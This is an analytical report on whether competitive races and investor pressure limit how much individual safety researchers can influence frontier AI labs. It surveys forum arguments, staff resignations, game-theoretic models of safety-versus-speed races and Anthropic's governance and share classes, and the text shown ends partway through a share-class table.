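# Race Dynamics and Investor Pressure as Limits on Individual Researchers' Influence in AI Companies

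## The objection, premise by premise

Frontier labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train the most capable AI models. Their leaders decide which model to train next, how long to test it, when to release it and who may use it. Some researchers think careless decisions could end in catastrophe, and some of them join the labs hoping to make the decisions more careful. *Should you work at a leading AI lab* (2023), from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the chance to shape a lab's approach as one reason to take such a job. Koehler (2024) updated that advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, after a year of events that had made the organisation more worried about the labs, and concluded that "it's complicated".

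An insider, in this report, is an employee of a frontier lab who took the job to make its decisions safer, usually a safety researcher without executive power. The structural objection to the insider's plan is that competition and finance, not individual staff, determine what a lab trains and releases. The argument runs as follows.

1. Rivals are close behind. A lab's lead, meaning how far it is ahead of its nearest rival in time, is short.
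2. Caution costs time. Longer tests and extra safeguards have a time cost, which is the delay they add to training or release.
3. Lost time costs a lab customers, capital and staff. It therefore has little slack, meaning delay that it can accept without losing its position or its funding.
4. Leaders who know this choose speed. Those who choose otherwise lose their posts, or their companies lose their place to faster ones.
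5. So an individual employee does not change what the lab trains and releases.

How far this argument applies depends on how long a safety measure would delay a lab and how much delay the lab could absorb without serious damage, but the argument's proponents seldom state either quantity. Competition rules the measure out only when the first is greater than the second. If a lab can absorb a delay of two months, its leaders can choose to spend two more weeks on testing, however fierce the race, but they don't have that choice if it can absorb only three days. The objection may therefore be right about one measure at a lab and wrong about another at the same lab in the same month.

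The premise that caution slows a company down is disputed, though it looks like the safest of the premises. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic deny any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because their more powerful models also seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. If customers want a well-behaved model, some safety work pays for itself. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view and points to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and to Boeing, whose managers knew about flaws in the 737 MAX before two crashes killed 346 people. Both companies are still giants of their industries, which is decent evidence that a company can survive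 cutting corners. It is weaker evidence that cutting corners helped them, since both were already giants and both suffered heavy losses afterwards.

The premise about leaders combines two mechanisms. In the first, leaders avoid delay because they expect it to hurt their companies. Formal models of technology races describe this case. Belief is enough to drive it, so a chief executive who wrongly thinks a rival is a month behind will hurry just as much as one who is right. The second mechanism is selection. Cautious leaders lose their posts or their companies shrink, and after some years the people running the frontier labs are the ones who hurried. Selection works without foresight, but only if the competition is real and has lasted long enough to have this effect.

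The last step is the weakest. The premises support only the conclusion that no employee can make the lab accept a delay longer than its slack, which is narrower than the conclusion usually drawn from them. They don't rule out success for an insider who cuts a three-week test to three days, because that person lowers *c* without changing the lab's pace.

### Pressure from rivals and pressure from money

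The premises involve two different pressures, one from competitors and one from capital. Race dynamics is the pressure on each competitor to move faster and accept more risk because the others might get ahead. Financial pressure comes from investors and the need for revenue. Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, named both in September 2026, speaking in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers carry on, despite believing their technology could cause human extinction, because of commercial incentives mixed with a belief that they are racing less responsible developers.

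Investor pressure and race pressure can each exist without the other. When the researcher Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026, she objected to its advertising. Tech Brew (2026) quoted her warning that the company was building an economic engine with "strong incentives to override its own rules". Her complaint did not involve rivals, and a monopolist that sold advertisements would face the same temptation. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, argued against a pause for reasons that did not involve investors. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he said that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

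Fear of rivals could also lead a company's leaders to choose speed even if they were indifferent to profit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on model training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Nolan reported him as saying that staff there understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no other company would act as responsibly.

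Financial pressure and the fear of rivals need different remedies. More patient investors would relieve the financial pressure but not the fear of rivals. A coordinated slowdown, in which several labs or countries each agree to slow down if the others do, would relieve the fear of rivals, and Anthropic has asked for something close to it. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported in June that the company, days after filing confidentially to go public, suggested that the world might benefit from slower development, provided that its global peers agreed and that someone could enforce the agreement. Anthropic did not offer to slow down alone while its rivals continued.

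### Who makes the objection

The objection appears mostly in forum posts that advise people against lab jobs, and more recently in statements by lab employees. In an early version, *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (7 February 2024), Remmelt gave four reasons against doing safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, including "shifts under competitive pressure". As evidence, Remmelt wrote that DeepMind had merged with Google Brain to do research that Google could sell, that OpenAI had set up a company and partnered with Microsoft to release ChatGPT, and that Anthropic had told investors it would build a model ten times more capable. Remmelt added that managers can order employees to do research they never signed up for, and that employees can then comply or be fired.

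The list shows that all three organisations moved towards commerce while they employed people who worried about safety. It doesn't show that those people made no difference, because nobody knows how far the organisations would have moved without them. In the discussion under the post, Derek Shiller asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. Remmelt answered that employees who narrowed what the systems were for would help, but that those who could never catch up with the pace of scaling had nearly ceremonial jobs. Shiller thought that even a ceremonial job might be worth holding, since someone in it could keep track of events, eat lunch with the engineers who make models more capable, and leave a paper trail of warnings. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours also disagreed with Remmelt, and wrote that a lab job, even outside safety, could be the best step for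 some readers.

Joe Rogero's *So You Want to Work at a Frontier AI Lab*, posted on 11 June 2025, is less compromising. When software engineers asked whether they should work at such a company, Rogero always said no. Rogero thought it plainly true that nobody entering the field now could slow the development of superhuman AI from inside a lab, because the most reckless developer sets the pace. Rogero states the structural objection most clearly in replies to readers. If Anthropic failed to keep up with OpenAI, Rogero wrote, it would probably stop attracting investment and decline. So even if its own alignment researchers (those who work on making AI systems do what people intend) advised against training the next model, the company could not follow that advice for long. That reply contains nearly the whole numbered argument. By saying "for long", Rogero concedes that the company could follow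 the advice for a while, but gives no estimate of how long.

Lab employees now say similar things. More than 1,300 of them signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development, and Coxon resigned two months later. In his statement, he asked researchers at the labs whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway", and clearly thought that they should not. The forum writers use this argument as a reason to stay out of the labs, but Coxon had evidently heard it as a reason to stay in them and keep quiet.

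### Three conclusions that come apart

People who make the objection tend to conclude that the company has little choice about its pace, that the employee makes no difference to what the company does, and that the company's caution is futile because the world would get the same model from another lab anyway. Any one of these conclusions can be true while the other two are false, as the example of an imaginary lab, Alder, and its only rival, Birch, will show.

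Suppose Alder's customers would leave after a three-week delay. Within that time, a tester persuades the managers to run one more test. The test exposes a dangerous fault, and Birch's engineers read the published result and repair the same fault in their own model. Alder had little choice about its pace, but the tester and the company's caution still made a difference.

If Alder were instead rich and two years ahead, with a founder who decided everything alone and listened to nobody, no employee would make any difference. But the founder could wait a year without losing anything, and the world would be safer for that year because nobody else could build the model.

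In the final case, a foundation funds Alder and asks for nothing in return. A researcher persuades the managers to shelve a dangerous model, and Birch releases an equally dangerous one the same week. Alder was free of investor pressure and the researcher changed its decision, but this did not reduce the danger.

Rogero's post contains all three conclusions. Rogero writes that the most reckless driver sets the pace, which is a claim about futility. He also argues that an insider would have to push an entire organisation against its economic incentives, which is a claim about the company's lack of choice. His doubt that one more researcher would substantially improve the odds is about the employee. These claims need different evidence. Records of what labs lost when they delayed can help show how free a company is to choose, but not how quickly a rival fills the gap.

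The forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* replies directly to the futility claim. It proposes that one of the leading companies close and announce that it did so because its product might end the human race. Another lab could replace the company's models, but not so easily the announcement, which would be a warning to governments that the danger was serious and a sign to other labs that coordination might be possible. The post concedes that a shutdown would probably not bring regulation by itself. A reader added that only OpenAI or Anthropic could achieve this effect, since most people would assume that a smaller company was failing and using the danger as an excuse. Both points seem right, and they leave the futility claim true of models but doubtful for public acts by the largest labs.

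Lab leaders who say they must hurry because their rivals are less responsible assume that it matters which lab finishes first. If it does, then whatever makes one lab more responsible than another also matters, and that presumably includes the views and habits of its staff. These leaders can consistently argue that slowing down would hand the lead to someone worse, but not that it makes no difference who works at the leading lab, unless the staff have nothing to do with its being better.

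### Bias and rank

Two other objections to lab jobs often appear alongside the structural one. The first is that pay and colleagues distort an employee's judgment. Remmelt wrote that long hours at a for-profit company, among colleagues on the same pay, make it hard to think clearly about safety. The second is that junior employees lack the rank to be heard. Rogero expects labs to reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers, which would leave newcomers with little to act on. A commenter under the post *AI safety has 12 months left* went further, writing that safety researchers "never had any leverage in the first place".

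The three objections need different remedies. Paying the insider's salary from an outside fund would remove most of the worry about bias, and a promotion would address rank. Neither would resolve the structural objection, which applies to an incorruptible chief executive as much as to a new hire, since both face pressure from the same rivals and investors. Rogero's list of what an insider must do to steer a lab mixes all three objections: win a position of influence, avoid capture by the company's outlook, push the organisation against its economic incentives, and survive the backlash. Only the push against incentives is structural, although the backlash may follow from it.

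Some testimony from September 2026 helps to tell them apart. Marks wrote that the more senior an AI developer's employees are, the more concerned they tend to be. If so, low rank is not the main obstacle, because the worried people are near the top, and high pay has not removed their concern. For example, Axios quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had paused some of its frontier work after a security incident, but a little over a week before he wrote, it had begun to train a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. This fits the structural objection well, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that senior people weigh the dangers against the gains and carry on because, on balance, they want to.

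### Counterfactual influence and replaceability

An insider's counterfactual influence is the difference between what happens with them in the job and what would have happened without them. To claim that an insider makes no difference is to claim that this influence is zero. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing in a person's or company's place.

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill 2013, in print 2014) gives the example of Sophie, who works for a charity and saves ten lives a week. Such jobs are competitive, so if she had turned hers down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less efficient, who would have saved nine. Her counterfactual influence is 10 − 9 = 1 life a week.

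A safety tester in Sophie's place might find ten dangerous faults a year where the next applicant would have found nine. Replaceability limits the tester's influence to at most one fault, because someone else would have found the other nine. Competition can reduce that influence to zero, because if repairing the remaining fault takes longer than the lab's slack, the managers release the model unrepaired no matter who holds the job.

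Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, pointed out that one refusal sets off a chain of replacements rather than a single swap. The person who takes the lab job leaves another post, someone else fills that one, and every move in the chain counts towards the effect of the refusal. 80,000 Hours, which had done much to spread the replaceability argument, later decided that it had overstated the argument. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it said that people who fit a job well are probably not especially replaceable, and that anyone who infers a low impact from replaceability needs a much more detailed analysis, like the one it had done for doctors. Neither Remmelt nor Rogero offers such an analysis for safety researchers.

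Glover (1975) examined an older form of this excuse in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*. He began with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover distinguished between making no difference and making only a small one, and thought that a difference often seems small only because the whole problem is so large. Saving one life is no less worth doing because millions of others remain in danger. A reader of Rogero's post made the same point about the labs, arguing that raising the odds of a good outcome from 20 per cent to 20.01 per cent would be an extraordinary achievement for a single career.

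Glover also distinguished two kinds of threshold. In an election, one vote either decides the result or changes nothing. In a power shortage, one household's heater lengthens the blackout by perhaps a hundredth of a second, which nobody notices, but the hundredths add up. For the second kind, he proposed a principle of divisibility: if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each causes a hundredth of it. In his example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager can feel the loss of one bean, but the combined thefts leave the villagers hungry.

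The choice to release a model is all-or-nothing, like an election, so an employee's memo has no direct effect unless it changes the outcome. But testing can be more or less thorough, so many small contributions to it can add up. The structural objection is therefore more convincing for releases than for the quality of the work that precedes them.

Glover did not excuse the scientist even where someone else would do the same work. A scientist who refuses can do something more useful elsewhere, can campaign against the research without looking like a hypocrite, and may change colleagues' opinions. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he allowed that these side effects may be too weak to settle the matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects.

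Replaceability also creates a problem for the critics of lab jobs. MacAskill considered an engineer who joins a petrochemical company to give away much of the salary. Someone else would have taken the job, so the engineer adds no emissions and might even cause fewer than the replacement would have. By the same reasoning, if one more employee changes nothing at a frontier lab, joining does no harm. Some people would still refuse on grounds of integrity, like George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, who turns down weapons work that a more zealous colleague will then do. But Remmelt and Rogero are arguing about consequences when they claim that lab jobs do damage on balance.

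They can hold both views only if staff can add to a lab's speed but not to its caution. Rogero asserts such an asymmetry, writing that if safety work can also advance capabilities, labs will use it to do that. The premises would explain the asymmetry, because a discovery that brings the next release forward uses none of the lab's slack and its leaders can adopt it at once, whereas one that calls for a delay has to compete for whatever slack there is.

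## How a race leads developers to trade safety for speed

Lab leaders who expect a delay to hurt their companies have a reason to choose speed, even if they would all rather go slowly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents this reasoning as a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and any of them can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

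Each team has a capability *x*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, *x* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions have no effect, since those teams never finish.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skimping on safety helps a team more when μ, the maximum capability, is small. It adds at most one point to a team's score, which seldom changes the winner if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but largely decides who wins if they range from 0 to 0.1.

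Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The equilibrium depends on what the teams know about each other.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two imaginary labs, Alder and Birch, are the only competitors, capabilities range from 0 to 2, and enmity is 1. Alder's capability is 1.4 and Birch's is 1.1, so Alder's lead, measured in capability rather than months, is 0.3.

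If both labs know both numbers, Alder can't be very careful. At a safety level of 0.5, Alder would score 0.9, and Birch could beat it with a safety level just under 0.2. Birch would take that gamble because it would have nearly a one-in-five chance of success, and it gets nothing if Alder wins. Alder is sure to stay ahead only at a safety level of 0.3 or below, where Birch could not overtake it even by dropping every precaution. Alder therefore chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

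In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.8 would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 per cent, and a lead of 1 would remove it. Lower enmity also reduces the risk. If enmity were 0.5 and Alder's lead were still 0.3, Alder could choose a safety level of 0.6. Birch could still overtake by choosing a level just under 0.3, but letting Alder win would be worth as much to Birch as winning that way (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

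If each lab knows only its own capability, it has to guess how close the others are. Each lab's equilibrium safety level is then *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), where *n* is the number of labs. For Alder and Birch, this is *x*/2, so Alder chooses 0.7 and Birch chooses 0.55. Alder still wins, and the chance of disaster is 30 per cent.

If the labs don't know even their own capabilities, they all choose the same level of safety. Lowering *s* by a small amount ε raises a lab's chance of winning by ε/μ, and a win is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*). For Alder and Birch that is 1, so both take every precaution and there is no risk. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case resembled the AI research of their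 day, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Labs now publish benchmark scores with most new models, so they are much nearer to the case in which every lab knows all the labs' capabilities.

The same two labs thus face a risk of 0, 30 or 70 per cent depending only on what they know. Alder and Birch are close, and once they know it, each can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. A lab that doesn't know where it stands has to reckon that the same cut will probably change nothing except the danger. Knowledge can also reassure. If Birch's capability were 0.2, an Alder that knew this would take every precaution, while an Alder that knew only its own capability would still run a 30 per cent risk. But averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, the close races do more harm than the reassurance does good. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas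 give these average chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two labs, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five labs, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More labs and more enmity usually make the race more dangerous. Five labs that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, each choose a safety level of 0.4, although all five would be better off if everyone chose 1, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But when capability matters far more than risk-taking and each lab knows only its own capability, extra labs make the race safer, because only weak labs take risks and the best of many labs is rarely weak. When enmity and μ (the importance of capability relative to risk-taking) are both low, it can be safer for labs to know each other's capabilities than to know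 only their own.

### An employee inside the model

The model treats each team as a single decision-maker, but an insider could change some of its quantities. The most promising is how much time safety work takes. Armstrong and colleagues fix this, so that each unit of safety takes one unit off the score. Suppose that an Alder researcher finds a way to run the same tests in half the time, which makes the score *x* − *s*/2. Even if Birch is just as close and Alder's leaders are not willing to take more risk, Alder can now raise its safety level from 0.3 to 0.6 before Birch becomes a threat, and the chance of disaster falls from 70 to 40 per cent.

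Labs may, however, use some of that improvement to move faster. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which companies also profit from a more capable system. When safety becomes cheaper, they build riskier systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit. The exception is a company already so close to the limit of performance that it can gain little more speed. There, any safety improvement reduces the risk. Small improvements may therefore do more good at a reckless company than at a fairly careful one.

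A faster race may cancel only part of the gain from better safety work. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated this effect for three competing labs, starting from a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept their pace, the chance would fall to 63 per cent. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. Across several improvements of this kind, the faster race cancelled between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain. Gan also raised the share of computing power that every lab uses for safety from 5 to 25 per cent. The labs again raced faster, but the chance of catastrophe still fell to 54 per cent. On these figures, an insider can reduce the danger even if the lab never slows down.

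Enmity is harder for an employee to change, because the leaders are the ones who feel it. To reduce it, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, and researchers who work with their counterparts at other labs might contribute a little to the first two. Enmity also matters in the model of competing states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). In that model, if the rivals are only moderately hostile, the one that is behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

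Lab leaders usually justify racing by saying that their rivals are less responsible. They say they fear a rival's failure, which is different from enmity in the sense of disliking a rival's success. Good evidence about a rival's precautions could calm that fear, and safety researchers are the people best able to judge that evidence. It would not sway a chief executive who simply can't bear to come second.

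An insider can also influence what rivals know by publishing results or arguing for secrecy. The 2013 model implies that secrecy about capabilities is usually safer, though later models reach a different conclusion. No employee can change the number of labs or the value of μ, and an employee can barely affect the lead. In this model, an engineer who speeds up Alder makes it slightly safer, while the same engineer at Birch would make Alder slightly more reckless.

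### When second place is worth something

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the lab with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) instead assume that a small advantage only improves a lab's odds. In both models, labs that know each other's capabilities take more care if they are far apart and cut corners if they are close. The corner-cutting has the larger effect when a small lead decides the race, as in the original model, but the added care outweighs it when luck matters more. In that case, it is often safer for labs to know each other's capabilities than only their own. The danger of sharing this information therefore seems to come mostly from the assumption that the higher score always wins.

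Gan models a softer contest of this kind, in which three labs race through the period between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, compared with one in three if all finish together, and the prize is only half of what the labs have at stake. The labs nevertheless put half their computing power into research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a single rule set a common pace to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

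Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at this speed, and took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model therefore can't establish that real labs are in such a race. It is more useful for seeing how much the outcome depends on the prize. If arrival dates count half as much, the research share falls from 50 to 8 per cent of computing power and the chance of catastrophe falls to 49 per cent. With two labs instead of three, the figures are 11 and 53 per cent.

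Insiders often ask for another month of delay, and Gan also used the model to calculate how much that month would have to reduce the hazard, meaning the danger added up over the whole period, before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 per cent is enough. A racing lab requires 8.3 per cent, or 33 times as much. Of that, 7.5 points come from the contest, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the danger its speed adds, and the rest from ordinary impatience for profit. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the racing lab's requirement falls to 1.7 per cent. An insider's case for delay therefore has to be much stronger in a race than outside one, but it isn't hopeless, and it gets easier to make as the prize for arriving early shrinks.

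In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe slightly but gives up a large part of its chance of winning the race. If one lab cut its research from 50 to 10 per cent of its computing power, its rivals would cut theirs to 46 per cent, and the industry's chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 68 per cent. The cautious lab would finish about ten months after the others, and its chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in five. Even if it nearly stopped its research, it would achieve only 27 per cent of the risk reduction that would come from a rule holding every lab to the same pace. The lab's losses could be larger in practice, because the model leaves out the revenue it would lose along the way.

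In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that once the number of firms exceeds a critical level, all of them race even though success has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This would explain why some developers carry on while believing that their technology could kill everyone. It also limits what an insider can achieve by convincing leaders of the danger, since they may agree and still have no reason to stop. In the same model, however, a firm that convincingly commits to caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down too.

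*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines how far the winner's advantage can shrink before racing is no longer worthwhile. It models a race between two countries and lets the size of that advantage vary instead of assuming that the winner takes everything. In this model, the less predictable the technology is, the less a country gains by cutting safety to go faster. The paper argues that self-interest could lead both countries to a moratorium.

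### A race that goes on

In the 2013 model, each team picks a safety level once and keeps it until somebody wins, whereas real labs watch each other and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment, while the level of capability that people know how to handle safely rises at a steady rate. When the leading firm's capability is above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

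The result depends on how large the danger is compared with the profit from getting ahead. If the danger is relatively low, the firms race and would not gain from a pact to stop. If it is high, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, because a leader does better by holding back for a while, even against a rival that never will. In between, both racing and pacing (advancing no faster than safety does) are equilibria. The firms would earn more by pacing together, but neither wants to do it alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples from this middle range, a loss of 1.5 per cent is enough to deter a leader from holding back against a rival that always races. In units of its initial profit, the leader would earn 0.3396 by holding back and 0.3448 by racing immediately.

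In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety can then grow faster and gives up less by not racing. In Gan's model, better safety research makes labs speed up, because it leaves less danger for an extra month of delay to remove. A safety researcher could have both effects at once, and neither model shows which is larger at a real lab. Fudenberg and Koh also found that if danger rises steadily with distance, a race is still possible even when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms' top speed.

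They then assumed that firms keep new models in-house for some time before releasing them. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival notices, so in the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. Knowing rivals' capabilities therefore makes restraint easier, the reverse of the 2013 result. In a one-time race, learning that a rival is close only gives a team reason to hurry, but in a continuing race, the same knowledge lets a firm hold back on condition that its rival does too. The frontier labs' situation looks more like a continuing race, so an insider who presses for openness about internal models is probably helping.

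Equilibrium models assume that players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They paired participants, who chose repeatedly between safe development, which gave one step of progress, and unsafe development, which gave one and a half steps and a larger immediate payment. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

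The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that their general taste for risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. Looking for other patterns among the 338 participants, the researchers found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead, and those who began unsafely tended to continue that way. These findings came from an unplanned search, so they deserve less weight than a successful prediction. The setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas a catastrophe would hurt others too. Still, if lab leaders behave at all like this, they respond more to a rival's latest move than to the size of the danger, and insiders who argue only about the danger are addressing the weaker influence.

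### Safety that pays for itself

In the 2013 model, every precaution slows development, but customers will pay for some kinds of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot. Bad legal advice from the chatbot about cancelling a booking would damage an agency's reputation, so the agencies pay for extra safety training. Competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The company that supplies the underlying model may spend too little, because it doesn't receive the full value of its improvements.

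Frontier labs are mostly in the supplier's position. Tsoy also covers only everyday errors, which more training data can reduce, and not catastrophes. An insider can therefore expect some market pressure to support work on unreliable answers, but can't count on any for work on loss of control.

A firm can also benefit from caution because it can learn from a rival's mistakes. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can release a product now or test it privately first. The first to release gains market share, but its release shows everyone whether the technology is safe. When private tests are poor and the two products are alike, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk, and they release too late to maximize their joint profit. When the tests are good and the first release brings a large advantage, they release too early to maximize it.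 The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product in time to prevent further harm, so these reasons for waiting apply to faults that appear gradually and can be fixed, and much less to an irreversible disaster.

### Labs without a single will

All of these models treat a lab as one decision-maker. This may not matter much when a race has only one equilibrium, because anyone who ran the lab with the same aims would make the same choice. But the later models often have two equilibria. In some of Choi and colleagues' cases, both firms release early only because each fears missing out, and both would wait if each expected the other to wait. Fudenberg and Koh's middle range also has two equilibria of this kind. The outcome then depends on what leaders believe about their rivals, and many of those beliefs come from employees. A researcher who shows that a rival is further behind than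 the leaders think, or more willing to wait, can change the decision even though the competitive conditions are the same.

Labs may also differ in their aims. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its profits in a disaster, and they note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain. So the models support the claim that a race pushes labs towards speed, but they leave out employees and therefore can't show that employees make no difference.

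### How cautious firms shrink

The models above explain why leaders hurry when they anticipate losing, but not how selection removes the cautious ones. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumed that employers value ethical conduct and will pay for it, but pay less as their incomes fall. Children's labour is cheap, so a firm that hires children can lower its prices. A competitor that refuses either goes out of business or earns less. Owners who earn less will give up less to keep children out of the factory, so child labour can spread without anyone becoming greedier.

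Only misconduct that saves money spreads in this way. Shleifer contrasted bribes that reduce a firm's taxes with bribes for permits that the firm should have received free. Tax bribes lower costs, so competitors have to copy them, while permit bribes raise costs and give the firm a reason to complain to the police. By the same logic, competition would lead developers to skip slow tests for rare dangers, but not to release models that annoy customers. Competition can select people as well as firms. Where senior officials auction posts that bring in bribes, only candidates willing to collect the bribes can afford the posts.

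An insider can do less about selection than about anticipation. Better information can slow leaders who hurry because they overestimate a rival, but if the market removes cautious leaders, an insider who persuades one to be careful may only hasten that leader's departure. Persuasion can still work where a firm has rents, which are profits beyond what it needs to survive. Shleifer's examples were Nike, which could afford to respond to protests because of its famous name, and the richest universities, which could resist commercial projects for longer than poor ones. Rents are one source of a lab's slack, so an employee's argument might succeed at a rich lab but fail at a struggling one.

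Shleifer doubted that persuasion could do much where competition left firms no excess profits, and he didn't expect customers to punish misconduct soon enough to save the honest firms. He was optimistic only about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and people pay more for ethical conduct as they get richer. But that improvement would come too late if misconduct caused an irreversible disaster first.

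But selection doesn't always favour reckless players. Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population in which strategies that earned more became more common. When the private risk was low and earnings strongly influenced which strategies spread, players who were always unsafe came to dominate. At the highest risk, players who began safely and then responded to what their opponents did won out. The outcome depended on how much of the harm from recklessness fell on the reckless player. A lawsuit or a recall that hurts only the careless lab does more to help careful labs survive than a catastrophe that strikes every lab alike.

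Economists also disagree about how much competition erodes ethics. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) concluded that intense competition doesn't crowd out the ethics of suppliers who care about consequences, except that it may lower the standards of highly ethical suppliers and non-profits. This exception is relevant to AI companies because OpenAI began as a non-profit and Anthropic's founders set out to be more careful than their rivals.

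## How investors and the need for capital constrain a lab

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could pay for frontier models with donations, so both turned to investors. Investors can limit a lab's freedom through votes, board seats and conditions attached to funding. The need for capital can also constrain a lab without any formal control. A lab signs contracts for computing power years ahead, and if only growth can cover the cost, its leaders have to pursue growth regardless of who sits on the board.

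It matters to an insider whether investors' votes or the lab's bills are the obstacle. A lab can remove the first obstacle by changing its charter. But if the bills are the obstacle, an insider could persuade the chief executive, the board and every shareholder that a model needs three more months of testing, and the company might still be unable to afford the delay.

### Who can vote at Anthropic

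A company must disclose who controls it before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, a kind of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

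Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors give up profit for safety without having to argue that shareholders will gain in the end, but it requires little caution of them. Under Delaware law, directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public benefit. The law sets no weights for these interests and protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so a member of the public who thought a release was reckless could not sue.

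Votes matter more than these duties. Anthropic divides votes among five classes of shares, and Lichtenberg (2026) explained how these classes work in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
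| F | The seven co-founders jointly (a single share) | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (a single share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
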